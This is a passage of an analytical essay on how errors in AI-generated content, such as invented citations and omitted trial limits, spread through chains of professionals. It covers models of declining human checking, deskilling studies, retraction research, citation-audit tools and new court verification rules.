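Everyone in the simulation uses the AI directly, so the simulation describes Ana and her fellow pharmacists better than it describes the committee. If the committee's members also stop checking because their colleagues have, the catch rate could fall too low to keep errors from growing along the chain.

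### The tipping equation

Biswas also derives an equation for a simpler case, in which everyone is alike and chooses between being careful and using the AI unchecked:

u = σ(θ(su − c))

- u is the share of people who do not check.
- s is the strength of the social pull, so su is the extra appeal of not checking when a share u of people don't.
- c is the advantage of being careful when there is no social pull.
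- θ is how strongly people respond to a difference between the two options. At zero they choose at random, and at high values they almost always take the better one.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

The right-hand side gives the share of people who would skip checking after seeing a share u skip it. Behaviour stops changing when the two shares are equal.

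With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the equation becomes u = σ(6u − 3). If 40% of people start out not checking, the share falls to 35%, then 29%, then 23%, and settles near 7%. If 60% start out not checking, it rises to 65%, 71% and 77%, and settles near 93%. A 50% share also satisfies the equation, but any small change would send it toward 7% or 93%.

Two stable outcomes are possible only if θs is greater than 4 and c lies in a certain range, which for these values is about 0.26 to 0.34. A temporary change in c can then have lasting effects. Suppose c starts at 0.35, and about 4% of people skip checks. A busy winter makes checking more burdensome and lowers c to 0.25, so the share who skip rises to 96%. When the pressure eases and c returns to 0.30, about 93% still skip checks, although only 7% would have done so if c had fallen straight from 0.35 to 0.30. Most people would start checking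 again only if c rose above 0.34.

The full simulation showed no such jump. Populations that began with low trust ended up in the same place as those that began with high trust at every strength of social pull, even with θ at 30. Biswas attributes this to differences between people, chance, and changes in the value of care as people learn. Checking would then fade gradually, which might be harder to notice than a sudden collapse. Biswas did not fit either version to real users, so the numbers illustrate how a habit could spread but don't predict what will happen in any hospital.

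### When there is too much to check

People can also check a smaller share of AI output without becoming less careful. Suppose the committee has ten hours a month to check 20 memos. It spends half an hour on each and catches 75% of the errors. If AI lets the pharmacists write 60 memos a month, the committee can still check only 20 properly, so its overall catch rate falls to 25%.

Something similar may be happening in science. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such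 as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

These figures are partly reassuring because they show that many scientists do check. A backlog of untested hypotheses is also less dangerous than a stack of unchecked memos, since a hypothesis misleads nobody until someone treats it as a finding. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses.

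Checking a result takes more work in some fields than in others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that formal languages such as Lean have removed a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science by allowing results to be verified automatically. In biology, a scientist may have to make a protein and test it in a living system. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that as AI makes reasoning abundant, validation, physical evidence and trust will limit progress instead. That seems right for laboratory and clinical research. Even in mathematics, Lean checks only the formal statement, so someone can still claim that a correct theorem covers more than it does.

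Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. They may have checked some of the other answers outside the chat, by opening the original paper or rerunning an analysis, which the messages wouldn't show.

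#### Reviewers who use AI

Peer reviewers face the same growing workload, and some hand the work to AI. According to K-Dense's *Reproduction, Not Generation, Is AI's Killer App for Science*, the AI-text detection company Pangram Labs estimated that AI fully generated about 21% (roughly 16,000) of the 76,139 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. If each paper had four reviews and the AI-generated ones were spread at random, 61% of papers would have received at least one.

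Detection software makes mistakes, and a reviewer might read a paper closely before having AI write up the comments. AI could improve some reviews, for example by looking up every reference. But an editor usually can't tell these reviews from ones in which AI supplied the verdict. An editor who relies on a reviewer's AI-written verdict is relying on AI at second order, and a scientist who trusts the paper because the editor accepted it is doing so at third. If the paper's author used a similar AI system, the review may miss the same mistakes, so the author's claim passes what looks like an independent check.

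### Losing the skill to check

Even people with the time and motivation to check may become worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those performed without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

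The fall was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), but the study was not randomised. According to the review, a change in the mix of patients, the season or an existing trend could explain the fall instead.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table gives the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

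| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results before. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Three doctors with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. The margin of error for that group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

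The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that lost skill may return once people stop using AI. That would not help in most workplaces, where people keep their AI systems and only sometimes have to work without them. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

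Neither study measured whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, the skill that matters most for people further along a chain. Finding a polyp without help is a related but different skill. A pharmacist, for example, could write a good summary from scratch and still be poor at spotting an omission in a fluent one.

### Whether shared knowledge could collapse

Checking also produces knowledge that other people use. When Ana reads a trial report to check one summary, she learns something about how such trials work, and her colleagues learn from her. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what could happen if accurate AI advice removed people's reason to check.

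In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how ageing affects the kidneys, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's test results. Case knowledge is useless without general knowledge. When people work on a case, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, but they aren't rewarded for this. AI gives them case knowledge but adds nothing to general knowledge, so they make less effort and general knowledge grows more slowly. Old knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes.

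If X is the precision of shared knowledge, K is what one generation's effort adds to it, and D is how much the world changes between generations, then

next generation's X = 1 ÷ (D + 1 ÷ (X + K))

Suppose D is 0.1 and K is 5. A stock of 5 then stays at 5, because new learning exactly replaces what goes out of date. If AI reduces K to 2 and K stays there, the stock falls to 4.1, then 3.8, and settles near 3.6. But effort brings less benefit when there is less general knowledge to combine it with, so people make less effort. K then drops below 2, and the stock falls further.

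Whether the fall stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward drops by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, a 10% drop in the reward reduces effort by 10%. At an elasticity of 4, it reduces effort by about 34%.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that if the elasticity is below 4, shared knowledge settles at a positive level, which is lower when the AI is more accurate. If the elasticity is above 4, shared knowledge can fall to zero. With moderately accurate AI, this happens only if shared knowledge starts out too low. Once the AI passes a certain accuracy, it happens regardless of the starting level.

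In both cases, better AI helps people at first, but beyond some level of accuracy the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better advice. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper describes a policy of temporarily banning AI agents to let shared knowledge recover, then permanently capping their accuracy. In the model, better sharing of human knowledge always leaves people better off.

The worst result depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call it the model's pivotal unknown and argue that professional norms, curiosity and institutional duties can keep people learning even when AI answers their immediate questions. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that required medical training makes effort less elastic. Kallel and El Louadi also note that people may put the saved effort into harder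 problems, which could add to shared knowledge.

The model also simplifies people by treating generations as identical and never overlapping. Robbins objects to this in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, arguing that including overlapping generations would change the model's conclusions about stability. In hospitals, generations do overlap, and a pharmacist who trained before AI may work beside younger colleagues for decades. That would slow the loss of knowledge, but what the older pharmacists know would still be lost when they retire unless the younger ones had learned it.

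The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is also out of date in some fields, since AI systems now prove new mathematical results. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which AI generates knowledge. Shared knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate AI advice can still reduce it as long as AI can't fully replace human learning.

The closest real-world evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite research showing that questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model, but programmers may now do the same reasoning in private chats and on company websites. Even if they learn as much there, outsiders can't read the exchange or correct wrong answers.

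## Whether later effects are harder to manage than first errors

A person who gets a wrong answer in a private chat can reopen the chat, question the answer and look up the source. People further along the chain usually can't, so an error seems likely to become harder to manage as it spreads. Managing an error involves four tasks. For the missing age limit, they would look like this:

| Task | Before Ana sends her memo | Months later, when a nurse has doubts |
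|---|---|---|
| Detecting the error | Compare the summary with the trial report | Notice that one line of a protocol doesn't suit very old patients |
| Tracing it | Reopen the chat | Work back through the protocol and the memo, then find everyone else who used either |
| Correcting it | Add a few words | Rewrite the protocol, tell 40 nurses and three other hospitals, and review the patients over 75 |
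| Holding someone responsible | Ana | Ana, the committee, the hospital or the AI system's developer |

Every task takes more work later. But there are more people to do it, and some of them know more about elderly patients than Ana does.

### An argument with five premises

The case that later effects are harder to manage rests on five premises:

1. People late in a chain often cannot see that AI was involved.
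2. Corrections reach fewer people than the original claim did.
3. Later checks often share the claim's original source.
4. The people who could check most cheaply do not bear most of the cost of failing to check.
5. Several people share the responsibility, so nobody clearly has to act.

Ana has little reason to check, so the error passes to people who don't know to look for it. Any checks they make may lead back to the same AI summary. When somebody finds the error, the correction reaches only some of the people who rely on the claim, and no one is responsible for telling the rest.

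Apart from the first premise, all of this could happen with a human mistake, so much of the best evidence comes from research papers that journals have retracted, or publicly withdrawn, mostly because of human error or fraud. A retraction is more public than any correction to a hospital memo will be, though a hospital has far fewer people to reach.

### Whether later readers catch more

Many workers hide their AI use, so the committee and the nurses usually have no special reason to doubt a memo. But they may not need one to catch an error. A lawyer who looks up an invented case, for example, will find that it doesn't exist, even without knowing that a chatbot wrote it.

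An error that reaches more people is also more likely to be noticed. If each of 40 nurses has a 2% chance of noticing the missing age limit, and they notice independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 55%. With 200 nurses, it is 98%. The real figures would be lower, because the nurses all read the same plausible sentence and tend to miss the same things. The nurse who notices also has to tell someone, and by then some patients may have taken the drug.

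Later readers can be better checkers than earlier ones. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic review (a study that combines the trials on a question) of the drug ivermectin as a treatment for Covid-19. The reviewers screened each trial for signs of unreliability, such as missing ethics approval or implausible results. In the first update they excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, which materially changed the conclusions. They had taken no part in the trials but were in a better position to judge them than most doctors.

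AI also lets people do some late checks with very little work, including checks too large for any journal to do by hand. In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to audit biomedical papers published since January 2023. The system verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 that were probably fake, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

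That is far fewer than the almost 147,000 invented references that Zhao and colleagues estimated for 2025 alone. One likely reason is that the newer audit left out references without an identifier from PubMed, the main catalogue of medical papers. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues estimated how many of the flagged references were fake, but not how many fakes the system missed.

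Software is less useful for finding problems in a real source. Mo and colleagues list programs that find copied images, odd phrasing and impossible averages, but none of these will catch invented patient data that look plausible. People still have to compare a trial's published results with its original plan by hand. One project that did this for 67 trials in leading journals found that the researchers had added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without disclosing it.

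People close to the source can also see evidence that later readers can't. Mo and colleagues cite an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* analysed individual patients' data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of them. A doctor who reads the published paper doesn't have those data. A committee member could give Ana's memo and the trial report to an AI system and ask how they differ, but only if the memo identifies the trial.

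Errors are therefore not always harder to detect later. An invented reference, for example, may be easier to detect now than when it was first read a few years ago.

### Following an error through a chain

An error can be traced back to its source or forward to everyone who relied on it. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work tracing forward can take, even when every document lists its sources.

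Xu and colleagues searched 82,398 citations of 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included data from the trials in their calculations. Sixty trained student volunteers extracted the data, and the researchers recalculated 3,902 results without the retracted trials. In 68 reviews, at least one result changed enough to alter its implied conclusion. The researchers then searched 17,731 records and found 157 medical guideline documents that had used evidence from those reviews.

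Xu and colleagues' conclusion that a retracted trial affects about three reviews on average holds only for the 312 trials that entered any review. Across all 1,330 trials, the average is about 0.6, because more than three-quarters entered none. Most of these errors stopped early, but a minority spread widely. The search probably missed some affected documents, since it covered only those in English and not every guideline is in a searchable database.

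One of their examples shows why later checks can fail. A review compared dizziness in patients who took droperidol, an anti-nausea drug, with dizziness in patients who took a placebo. Journals have retracted all eight trials behind that result, which leaves no evidence for it. A 2014 guideline that used the review called the safety of anti-nausea drugs well established, given "the huge amount of clinical data available". That statement covered many drugs and may still be right. But a doctor who checked the guideline against the review would have found that they agreed, and might have taken this as confirmation.

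Ana's mistake would be harder to trace than a retracted trial, because hospital protocols rarely cite memos and no catalogue records who read a memo. Searching for her wording wouldn't help much either, since "older outpatients" would return thousands of documents that have nothing to do with Ana. The invented disease bixonimania, which *Quo Vadis?* (2026) also discusses, is easy to search for because its name is unusual.

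The advantage of acting early is clearest in tracing an error. Ana can find the source of the sentence in a minute if she has kept the chat, but nobody else can find it without her.

### Why corrections fall behind

A correction usually has to travel along the same chain as the claim, and it can stop at any link. Suppose each person who holds the claim has told four others. After three links, there are 84 people to reach (4 + 16 + 64). If everyone who gets the correction passes it to 70% of the people they told, it reaches about 2.8 people at the first link, 7.8 at the second and 22 at the third, or 39% of the total. If someone notices the error after only one link, the correction reaches 70% of the people who need it.

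Research papers offer a real comparison, because scientists often keep citing a paper after it has been retracted. *Research Misconduct and Medical Journals* describes a Covid-19 paper that the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted. Of 652 verified citations, 355 came more than three months after the retraction, and only 115 mentioned it. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* reports that 47% of the citations of retracted nursing papers came at least a year after the retraction. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports that scientists went on citing about 90% of retracted papers on brain and other nervous system tumours.

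These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Some of the citing papers were probably finished before the retraction, and others may have cited the work to criticise it. Systematic reviews are better evidence, because their authors are supposed to examine every trial they include. Even so, 38% of the reviews Xu and colleagues found came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials in them.

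Telling people directly doesn't solve the problem. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*. They emailed authors whose reviews and guidelines had cited retracted trials from one research group, and in some cases also alerted the journal. The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers: are we doing enough to put discredited research to rest?* (2023) reports that just over half of the authors replied, and that 80% said they were unsure how to proceed. In 44% of cases, removing the retracted trials would probably have weakened the conclusions substantially.

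Mo and colleagues write that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. This figure comes from Avenell and colleagues' work on a single research group, but Mo and colleagues give it straight after Xu and colleagues' results, so a reader could easily think it describes the same 847 reviews. Xu and colleagues say only that most of the reviews they found had not been corrected.

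The early figures for invented references are no better. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged were still uncorrected. Many of the journals may not have known about the fakes until the audit, so the figure reflects how few errors journals had found themselves more than how they respond to a warning. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* reports a broader study of more than 17,000 papers that people had already criticised on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Only 21.5% of them had a correction, though some of the criticisms were presumably minor or mistaken.

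A correction may not work even when it reaches people. They tend to keep using a claim in their reasoning after they have read and understood that it was wrong, which psychologists call the "continued influence effect." A nurse who has given the drug to older patients for a year may remember the old protocol better than the email that replaced it.

But many uncorrected errors do little damage. When Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials, about 79% of the results kept both their direction and their statistical significance. Results based on many trials changed least, because the good trials outweighed the bad ones. Corrections can also spread quickly when everyone uses the same copy. If the nurses read the protocol on a screen and never print it, the committee can change it for all 40 of them at once, although it can't change what the other three hospitals copied from Ana's memo.

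### Who pays for checking

Suppose Ana needs half an hour to check a summary, one summary in 20 contains a serious mistake, and repairing a mistake later takes the hospital 100 hours. If her check always finds the mistake, each check saves the hospital five hours on average. But if only two of the 100 hours would be Ana's, each check saves her an average of six minutes. She therefore loses 24 minutes by doing a check that saves the hospital ten times as long as it takes.

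Retractions fit this pattern only loosely. A trial's authors have the data and could check them most easily, yet in Xu and colleagues' sample they initiated only 9% of the retractions, while journals initiated 85%. Many of these authors had probably committed fraud and did not want to be caught, so the figure is weak evidence about honest mistakes. Mo and colleagues see the same mismatch among later readers, because much of the burden of finding unreliable trials now falls on systematic reviewers, who often lack the tools, training and support to do it.

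The premise is weakest where someone benefits from finding the error, as opposing lawyers do. Ana's employer could create a similar incentive by giving her time to check and asking her to record what she checked. Many pharmacists would also spend the half hour out of professional pride, even though nobody would know if they skipped it.

### When several people are responsible

After a chain of people has produced a harmful decision, each of them can blame someone else. The nurse followed the protocol, the committee trusted a qualified pharmacist, Ana used a tool that usually works, and the developer warned users to check the tool's answers.

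Haber, a law professor at the University of Haifa, argues that existing law leaves gaps here. Haber's main criticism is that the European Union's AI Act concentrates on the moment of use and provides no practical way to trace an error into other people's work. The Act places duties on providers, who put AI systems on the market, and on deployers, who use them for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. An individual professional such as Ana could formally count as a deployer, but the strictest requirements apply to high-risk uses, and summarising a trial with a general chatbot probably isn't one.

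In the United States, Rule 11 of the federal court rules makes lawyers vouch for what they sign. Haber cites an analysis by Jessica Gunder, which found that courts could punish lawyers who lied about invented cases, but that careless lawyers often escaped punishment. The rule gives lawyers a chance to withdraw a bad filing, and it sets a higher standard for punishing them when the judge raises the problem rather than the other side. Most penalties under the rule are small, although a few cases involving AI have cost lawyers much more. As of June 2025, only about a quarter of American jurisdictions had issued formal ethics opinions on generative AI.

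Professions without a licensing body have even fewer ways to deal with errors. Haber cites the invented citations in the Make America Healthy Again report, for which no professional regulator could discipline anyone. Lawsuits may not make up for the lack of a regulator, because they require a victim who knows that an error caused the harm, and they usually come after the error has spread.

But responsibility can be divided without being lost. A hospital can be liable for a dangerous protocol whether the mistake came from a chatbot, a tired pharmacist or a misprint, so a patient may not need to prove that AI was involved. Signatures also help, as in the Georgia divorce case, where the appeal court could fine the lawyer who had signed the briefs even though it didn't know where the invented cases came from. Responsibility is hardest to assign for documents such as memos and briefings, which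 many people edit and nobody signs.

### Haber's theory of invisible ripples

Haber combines several of these points in a theory he calls the "Invisible Ripple Effect". A professional first adopts an AI error without noticing it. Procedures designed for human work, such as peer review or a judge's approval, then give the error official standing, and other professionals build on it. Eventually nobody can tell it from legitimate knowledge. In his view, this differs from an ordinary mistake because the error persists and becomes widely used, though the original error may be no different.

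He distinguishes AI errors from information cascades, but the distinction holds best at the first link in the chain. The lawyers who cited the withdrawn CorMedix opinion were following a federal judge, much as people in a cascade follow one another.

Haber's account also differs from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow studied nuclear plants and other complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. Small failures in these systems can interact in ways that operators don't foresee and cause a sudden breakdown. Haber describes a slow loss of reliability, with no breakdown to investigate. The missing age limit fits this description well, because a 90-year-old's fall looks like any other fall.

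Haber acknowledges that he offers no formal method for detecting the effect, which he thinks people can see only in retrospect. He also warns that a lack of known cases doesn't mean there are none. That is true, but a theory whose worst cases leave no trace is compatible with almost any record. Researchers could test part of it by following Xu and colleagues' method, taking the invented references that audits have already found and counting how many later papers repeated each one. If almost none did, the effect would be rare in reference lists, though it might still be common in memos.

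#### Whether better models make more errors

Haber also claims that error rates rise as models improve. He bases this on a New York Times report from May 2025, but more recent figures don't show a general trend. In Artificial Analysis' tests, OpenAI's hallucination rate fell sharply with GPT-6 Astra and then rose somewhat with GPT-6.2 Astra, while Google's Gemini 4 models had far lower rates than either.

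A model's hallucination rate can also rise while it gives fewer wrong answers, because the rate is calculated only over the questions it fails to get right. Suppose an old model answers 50% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, so it gives wrong answers to 30% of all questions. A new model that answers 80% correctly and guesses wrongly on 75% of the rest has a higher hallucination rate but gives wrong answers to only 15% of all questions.

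Errors in published work can increase even as AI models improve, if more people use the models. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that an audit by Topaz and colleagues found an invented reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, which might include companies that sell fake papers as well as careless use of AI.

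#### Whether AI errors differ from human ones

Haber's evidence that some AI errors are new is stronger. He searched American federal decisions from 1980 to 2022 for cases where a court punished lawyers under Rule 11 for citing decisions that didn't exist, and found none. By July 2025, he had counted more than 75 federal cases involving such citations. His search terms were narrow and could have missed older cases, but the difference is large. Distortions are not new, since the opioid letter and the beta amyloid claim spread for years without AI.

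AI could reduce the total harm from errors even if each of its errors is harder to manage. Suppose 100 hospital memos contain ten mistakes when written without AI and four when written with it. If each AI mistake takes twice as long to find and correct, the hospital still spends 20% less time on mistakes. But if AI lets the hospital produce 200 memos instead of 100, at the same error rate, it spends 60% more time on mistakes than it did without AI.

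### Whether early errors compound

*The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, raises the longer-term concern that an early advantage or disadvantage in information and reasoning tools could keep growing. People who have good information and tools can recognise better ones and so improve what they have, while people with bad ones have more trouble seeing what is wrong.

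Forethought describes several ways AI could strengthen this effect. Developers train new models partly on text from older ones, and people's experience of early systems shapes what they expect and buy. An imperfect system that arrives first may also keep its users' trust after better ones exist. If Ana's hospital adopts a summarising tool that tends to drop age limits, and the staff get used to summaries without them, they might find a more careful competitor's summaries wordy.

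Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, identify three mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation, people's habit of leaving their thinking to AI, and feedback loops between people and AI systems. They argue that these probably amplify one another. For example, someone who has stopped checking answers is easier to mislead, and what they write may later help train a model. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a faster loop, in which one AI system reports the news and others collect and spread the report.

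Both groups of researchers also think the future could go well. Yang and colleagues think AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", meaning the ways people form beliefs, though not by default. Forethought imagines people tracing a claim to its source with a few clicks, which would make deception harder and honesty more rewarding. The nurse could then see that "older outpatients" began as "aged 65 to 75". Politicians and advertisers would adapt by using subtler language, but they would find it hard to fake a claim's history.

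Forethought expects some opposing forces. People lose trust in bad sources and look for new ways to judge claims, and reality limits how far beliefs can drift. The essay argues that AI may weaken these forces, because people adapt more slowly than AI changes what they read. It treats both very good and very bad outcomes as possible, and suggests that runaway decline might be more likely to outpace adaptation. The essay relies on history and plausible mechanisms, and doesn't estimate how strong any of the loops are.

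A simple calculation shows what such an estimate would need to cover. Suppose 100 new errors enter use each year, and each existing error leaves r errors a year later, after counting corrections, forgotten documents and fresh copies. If r is below 1, the number of errors in use settles at

100 ÷ (1 − r)

That is 200 errors if r is 0.5 and 1,000 if r is 0.9. The number grows without limit only if r is at least 1, which would mean people copy errors at least as fast as they correct or forget them. Nobody has measured r for AI errors, and it surely varies. It is probably low for an invented reference in an obscure paper and much higher for a plausible sentence in a protocol that other hospitals copy. Reducing r from 0.9 to 0.8 would halve the number of errors in use, as would halving the number that enter each year.

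## Ways to limit the spread of errors

People can limit errors by making fewer of them, catching more at each link, passing claims to fewer people, or getting corrections to more of those affected. Suppose ten errors enter a hospital, everyone who accepts one tells four others, and each recipient catches 60% of errors. After three links, about 83 more people have accepted an error. Each kind of remedy changes that number:

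| Change | People who accept an error |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| Half as many errors at the start | 41 |
| Recipients catch 80% instead of 60% | 20 |
| Each person tells two others instead of four | 20 |
| A correction later reaches half of the people | 41 still hold it |

In a chain with several links, better checking and narrower sharing limit errors more than a fix at the source does, because they work at every link rather than once. In a chain with only one link, halving the errors at the source would work just as well.

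### Fewer errors at the source

AI systems that search for real documents invent fewer references. Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, tested 100 references from specialised academic search tools and found that the tools almost never made one up. These tools retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code instead of the language model. Their remaining errors are subtler, such as citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. Haber points out that if an invented case has already got into the database an AI system searches, the system will cite it as real.

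Free chatbots have improved less steadily. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting requests to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 got worse again, with an error rate of 6.57%. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including less familiar ones that take longer to check.

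In March 2026, Google researchers proposed broader standards in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. An epistemic agent, in their sense, is an AI system that pursues knowledge without constant human input and changes what other people know. They want such systems to have three properties:

- **Competence.** Experts test the system in each field before wide use, including whether it can tell established facts from inference, opinion and speculation.
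- **Falsifiability.** The system shows what evidence and tools it used, and states the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.
- **Epistemic virtue.** The system is honest about the limits of its knowledge and looks for evidence against its own conclusions.

Falsifiability is the most relevant to Ana's memo. A system required to state when its conclusion stops holding might have written that the result applies only to outpatients aged 65 to 75. The researchers did not test this, and they acknowledge that a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. They also acknowledge that people may ignore a long explanation, or trust the system more just because it gives one.

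### Automatic citation checks

Looking up a reference is quick, but dealing with false alarms takes much longer. Naser's software took a median of 1.2 seconds per citation to search three catalogues, so a list of 50 takes about a minute. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checking programs on 104 references, of which 33 had a problem such as a wrong title or a work nobody could find. The most sensitive program caught 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. The program with the fewest false alarms flagged 20 sound references and missed 15 bad ones.

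At the rates measured in the test, the first program would wrongly flag about 20 of every 40 correct references. If 0.39% of references are invented, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, fewer than one flag in a hundred would point to an invented one. The test used only three documents, so the rates may differ elsewhere, but a publisher can't reject papers because of flags alone. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, found that many invented references recombine details of real publications, which makes them hard for people to check too. It recommends that software explain each flag and send it to the authors before peer review.

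ACL (2026), a large computational linguistics conference, used software to flag suspicious references in papers it had already accepted, and senior organisers then confirmed which of the cited works did not exist. The conference rejected more than 100 papers just before publication, and their authors had to go through the normal resubmission process. This stopped the errors from reaching the conference's readers, but an earlier check would have saved reviewers work and let authors correct honest mistakes.

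Other publishers have added penalties. GPTZero, which sells detection software, says it will scan every reference submitted to EMNLP, another conference in the field. A single unverifiable reference could get a paper rejected and all its authors excluded from the 2026 and 2027 conferences. arXiv now suspends authors for a year if it finds "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, according to CERN Courier (2026). Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support the ban but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale.

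These penalties give authors a strong reason to confirm that a cited paper exists, but little reason to check its findings. Readers could also wrongly take a label such as "references verified" to mean that the sources support the claims.

Software can check that too, if it has the source. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search databases and the web, caught these shares:

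| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The agent did badly on page numbers because free databases often omit the official ones. Its result on unsupported claims is more encouraging for the committee, which could give Ana's memo and the trial report to a similar system. But a planted error may be easier to find than a missing age limit, and these figures don't count false alarms.

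### What courts now require

Courts have mostly made people responsible for the checking. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that a federal appeals court in Denver will require lawyers, and people representing themselves, to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can ignore the affected argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose fines if someone violates the rule. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, Connecticut's state judges require independent checks of any citations, authorities and evidence that AI produced, and threaten penalties that could end a case.

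Other rules require disclosure. Yeary (2026) describes one in northern Texas, where a brief must disclose the use of generative AI on its first page and the judge can ask which parts the AI produced. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) goes further by requiring everyone who helped draft a filing to certify whether they used AI.

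Walter (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, argues that lawyers should instead submit the cited cases with the brief, and software should check them on arrival. This seems better suited to catching invented cases than disclosure rules, because a lawyer can disclose AI use and still cite one, and someone who copied from a search engine's AI summary may not realise there is anything to disclose. Certification does at least identify who should have checked the citations.

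It is too early to measure the rules' effect. Henderson reports that Charlotin has seen fewer cases with invented citations this year, and that he credits greater awareness and better models. The growth of his database is consistent with a decline. Its total rose from 979 on 1 March to 1,545 on 4 June, or about six new entries a day. It has since grown by about three a day, reaching more than 2,000 by mid-November, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The Denver rule can't explain the slowdown, since it has not taken effect.

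Hicks adds that most of the cases involve people without lawyers. A duty to check does little for them if they can't open the sources. They may be unable to pay for the databases they need, so Liu and colleagues recommend free public access to court opinions.

### Keeping the source and its limits attached

An article in the National Law Review proposes that lawyers link every cited case to a reputable database. A lawyer who tries to link an invented case will find no page for it. Ana could also link her memo to the trial, but that link would work even though the memo omits the trial's age limit.

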